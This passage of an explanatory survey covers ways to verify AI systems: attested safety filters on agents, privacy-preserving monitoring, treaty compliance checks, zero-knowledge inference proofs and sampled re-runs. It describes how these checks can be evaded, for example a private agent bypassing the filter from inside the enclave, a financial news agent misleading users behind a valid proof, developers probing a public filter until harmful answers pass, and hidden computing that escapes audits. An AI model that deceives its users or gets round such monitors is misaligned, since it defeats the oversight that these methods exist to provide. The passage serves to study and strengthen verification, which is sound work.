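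In this design, the TEE first loads and measures a public program that contains the filter. That program then loads the private agent and passes all its inputs and outputs through the filter. For each answer, the TEE signs the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer. The user compares the measurement with the published code.

The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Their two filters were Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web.

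| Step | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answer, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Answer, fact test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating the attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or under $5 a day, which is 18.5 times the $0.0104 an hour for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. In simulated attacks, verification caught every change to the filter's code, the attestation or the answer.

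Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not advertise attestation of a safety filter as proof that an agent is safe. Users can check the filter only if its code is public, so a malicious developer can test harmful answers on a private copy until some get through. Their example is a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. Filters also miss unsafe content even when no one is trying to evade them, and Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test.

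The private agent is also a risk because the TEE doesn't measure it. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the filter, so the researchers suggest letting developers load only text instructions. Their experiment also ran Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, so the attestation covered the code that requested a safety check but not the model that performed it.

A public agency could use similar evidence to defend its decisions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for each grant application that links the original file, the cleaned-up text, the model, the scoring rubric and the result. An applicant who appeals could have an auditor check that the agency used the declared model and rubric, while both stay secret. However, the cleaning step, which removes hidden instructions to the model, runs outside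 the TEE, so the auditor would have to repeat it on the original file to check that the agency hadn't dropped part of the application. Bicakci also stresses that these checks would not show that the score was fair.

### Monitoring a service without reading its users' chats

Regulators could extend the same idea to a whole service. In a June 2026 essay for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, Gloria Z argues that AI can be both private and monitored. The measured software could send every prompt through a safety classifier, pass flagged conversations to a second private system, and add a summary of each workload to a log that nobody can secretly edit. An auditor would check the quotes and the code without seeing any conversations. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing takes a similar approach, although a company rather than a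 regulator chose its rules.

The essay's case for this approach is mainly economic. Apple, Google, Meta and others already build attested services because customers want them, and an auditor can verify a machine much as a customer's app does. A regulator would then need to add requirements to existing systems instead of persuading companies to install something new.

Gloria Z recognizes that this incentive is limited. A company gains customers by protecting them from a dishonest operator, but gains little from making its system withstand a foreign intelligence agency. The break-ins at NEAR AI and Phala suggest that some companies don't reliably protect customers even from a dishonest operator.

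The essay calls hardware auditability the biggest problem. Outsiders can rebuild open-source software and compare hashes, but they can't do the same with a chip. If an auditor inspects the factory, everyone else has to trust the auditor. The vendor's control of the signing keys is a related problem.

Gloria Z proposes open hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security components of chips, some of which are already in commercial products. This is useful progress, but a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it, and today's AI accelerators are not open.

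### Why treaties are a harder case

Some proposals would use attestation to check compliance with an international agreement, such as a ban on training models above a certain size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives inspectors two tasks: verifying that a country's declared computing follows the rules, and verifying that the country has no significant undeclared computing. Attestation helps mostly with the first task, and even there it gives weaker assurance under a treaty.

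One reason is that the country under inspection may own the machines. It can open them at any time, and extracting a signing key can take less than $1,000 of equipment. A custody endorsement doesn't help if that same country has custody of the machines.

Trust in the chip vendor is also a problem. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so China would have to accept evidence that depends on keys under US jurisdiction. The United States would have the same objection to Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification built into chips, and say that countries may need to replace insecure chips.

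Even perfect attestation would leave out machines that nobody enrolled. It can also miss part of an enrolled machine's work, because the host can start a second virtual machine that the auditor never hears about. Gloria Z estimates how much this could matter. Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and hides 1% of their capacity:

0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

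At that rate, the hidden work takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Every quote the auditor receives in that time could be genuine.

Supporters have replies to each of these points. On physical access, Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies this principle when it monitors nuclear sites. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a key copied before inspectors sealed a machine would still work elsewhere, even if the seal stayed intact. Inspectors would have to seal each machine before the host country could access it, or make the machine generate new keys after sealing it.

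To address concerns about vendors, supporters propose open designs and mandatory signatures from several parties. Baker and colleagues also describe separate devices, installed outside the chips, that both sides would examine before installation. Some would record the data passing between chips, and others would measure power use. Several versions could work with existing chips without requiring countries to trust the chips' own reports.

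Such devices could also help find undeclared work. An auditor could compare a data center's declared workloads with its electricity use and network traffic. Gloria Z adds surprise challenges that a GPU can answer in time only if it already has the declared model in memory. None of these methods would find a hidden data center. For that, Baker and colleagues rely on methods such as whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

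These replies make attestation plausible as one source of evidence among several, but most of the equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, are the least mature. Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, and worries that chip manufacturing may by then have spread to too many countries for such controls to work.

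Domestic regulation is a much easier case. A regulator can order inspections, punish false declarations and require companies to rent machines from an independent cloud provider, so it doesn't need hardware that can withstand tampering by a government.

### Mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that ties it to those weights. It then runs the model and computes a proof that the answer follows from the committed weights and the prompt. The auditor can check the proof without a chip vendor's certificate, no matter who owns the machine.

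Until recently this was too slow for large models. In April 2026, Bicakci still called it computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, but two systems described in November 2026 have made that judgment out of date.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves answers from Qwen2.5-32B on a single GPU. A proof covering 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. Across the three models tested, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. The proofs are large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core.

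Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. The model has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. A proof is about 18.8 megabytes. By default it checks only one token, the most likely next one, and it doesn't check the random sampling that most chat services use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server needs to read the prompt.

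Both systems prove computations on a version of the model that uses only integers, because the floating-point arithmetic on ordinary servers can round differently depending on the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests. The proof therefore describes what customers get only if the provider serves the integer version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions, but its versions of two newer Qwen models score within two percentage points of the originals on standard benchmarks.

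Song's own design leaves the provider's normal software alone and proves a random sample of the work afterwards. If a fraction *f* of the work is wrong, *k* random checks find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

The sampling reduces the work of proving but can miss some cheating. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and 6.6 times as much proving work. So far Song has measured full proofs only on small models, including one with 0.6 billion parameters whose proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

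*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. An older full proof system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for the same 7-billion-parameter model. However, the faster method reveals some of the weights and values to the client, and one check can miss errors elsewhere in the network.

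TEEs and mathematical checks can also work together. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng et al., 2026) uses a TDX machine to check work done by an ordinary GPU. Such systems use a shortcut to check matrix multiplication. If the GPU returns *C* as the product *AB*, the TEE picks a random vector *r* and checks whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. For *n* × *n* matrices, this takes about *n*² steps instead of the *n*³ of ordinary multiplication, and a wrong *C* is likely to fail. The auditor then doesn't have to trust the GPU to calculate correctly, but the GPU's operator may still be able to read the data.

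### Re-running a sample of the work

The simplest check is to rerun some of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how this could work for a treaty. A country keeps records of what its chips did, and a data center that both sides trust repeats some of the declared workloads. Ideally, the data center reports only whether each declaration was true.

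The extra computation is roughly the share of work that the data center repeats. If 1% of declarations are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.01% are false, the chance falls to 3%, so sampling is much better at finding widespread cheating than a rare violation.

A repeated run may not match the original exactly because of rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) handles this with a fingerprint of the model's internal values that tolerates small differences. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and it produced no false alarms or missed changes in the paper's tests. Checking is faster than the original run because the checker can process the existing answer all at once, but the checker needs the weights and the prompt.

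If the model is secret, somebody has to trust the place where the check happens. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the sensitivity of this information to that of nuclear weapon locations. Attestation may be more useful at such a site than in the host country's own data centers, because inspectors from both sides could guard a small cluster around the clock. That would make it much harder to attach equipment to the memory, though both sides would still have to agree on whose chips to use.

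| Method | Reported cost | Whom the auditor must trust | Who can see the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Usually under 30% lower throughput for large models | Chip vendors, whoever holds the machine, and reviewers of the measured code | Nobody outside the TEE, if it works |
| FlashProve | 71 to 93 times the time to read the prompt | The proof system and its code | The provider sees the prompts |
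| Sable | 41 to 50 times the inference time | The proof system and its code | The provider sees the prompts, and repeated proofs leak the weights |
| Re-running a sample | The share of work repeated | Whoever repeats the work | The data center that repeats it |
| TOPLOC | Less than the original run for each check | Nobody else, if the auditor runs the check | The auditor sees the weights and prompts |

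Attestation is the only practical way in this table to back a privacy promise, because a provider has to read the prompt to generate a mathematical proof. Proofs are becoming affordable for the narrower task of checking whether a provider swapped the model. If the provider had to commit to every answer before learning which ones an auditor would pick, the auditor could demand proofs for one answer in a thousand. With each proof costing 50 times as much as the inference, that would add about 5% to the provider's computing bill.

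Neither proofs nor repeated runs would reveal work that a country never declared, so a treaty inspector would still have to count the chips. Song notes that a proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work.
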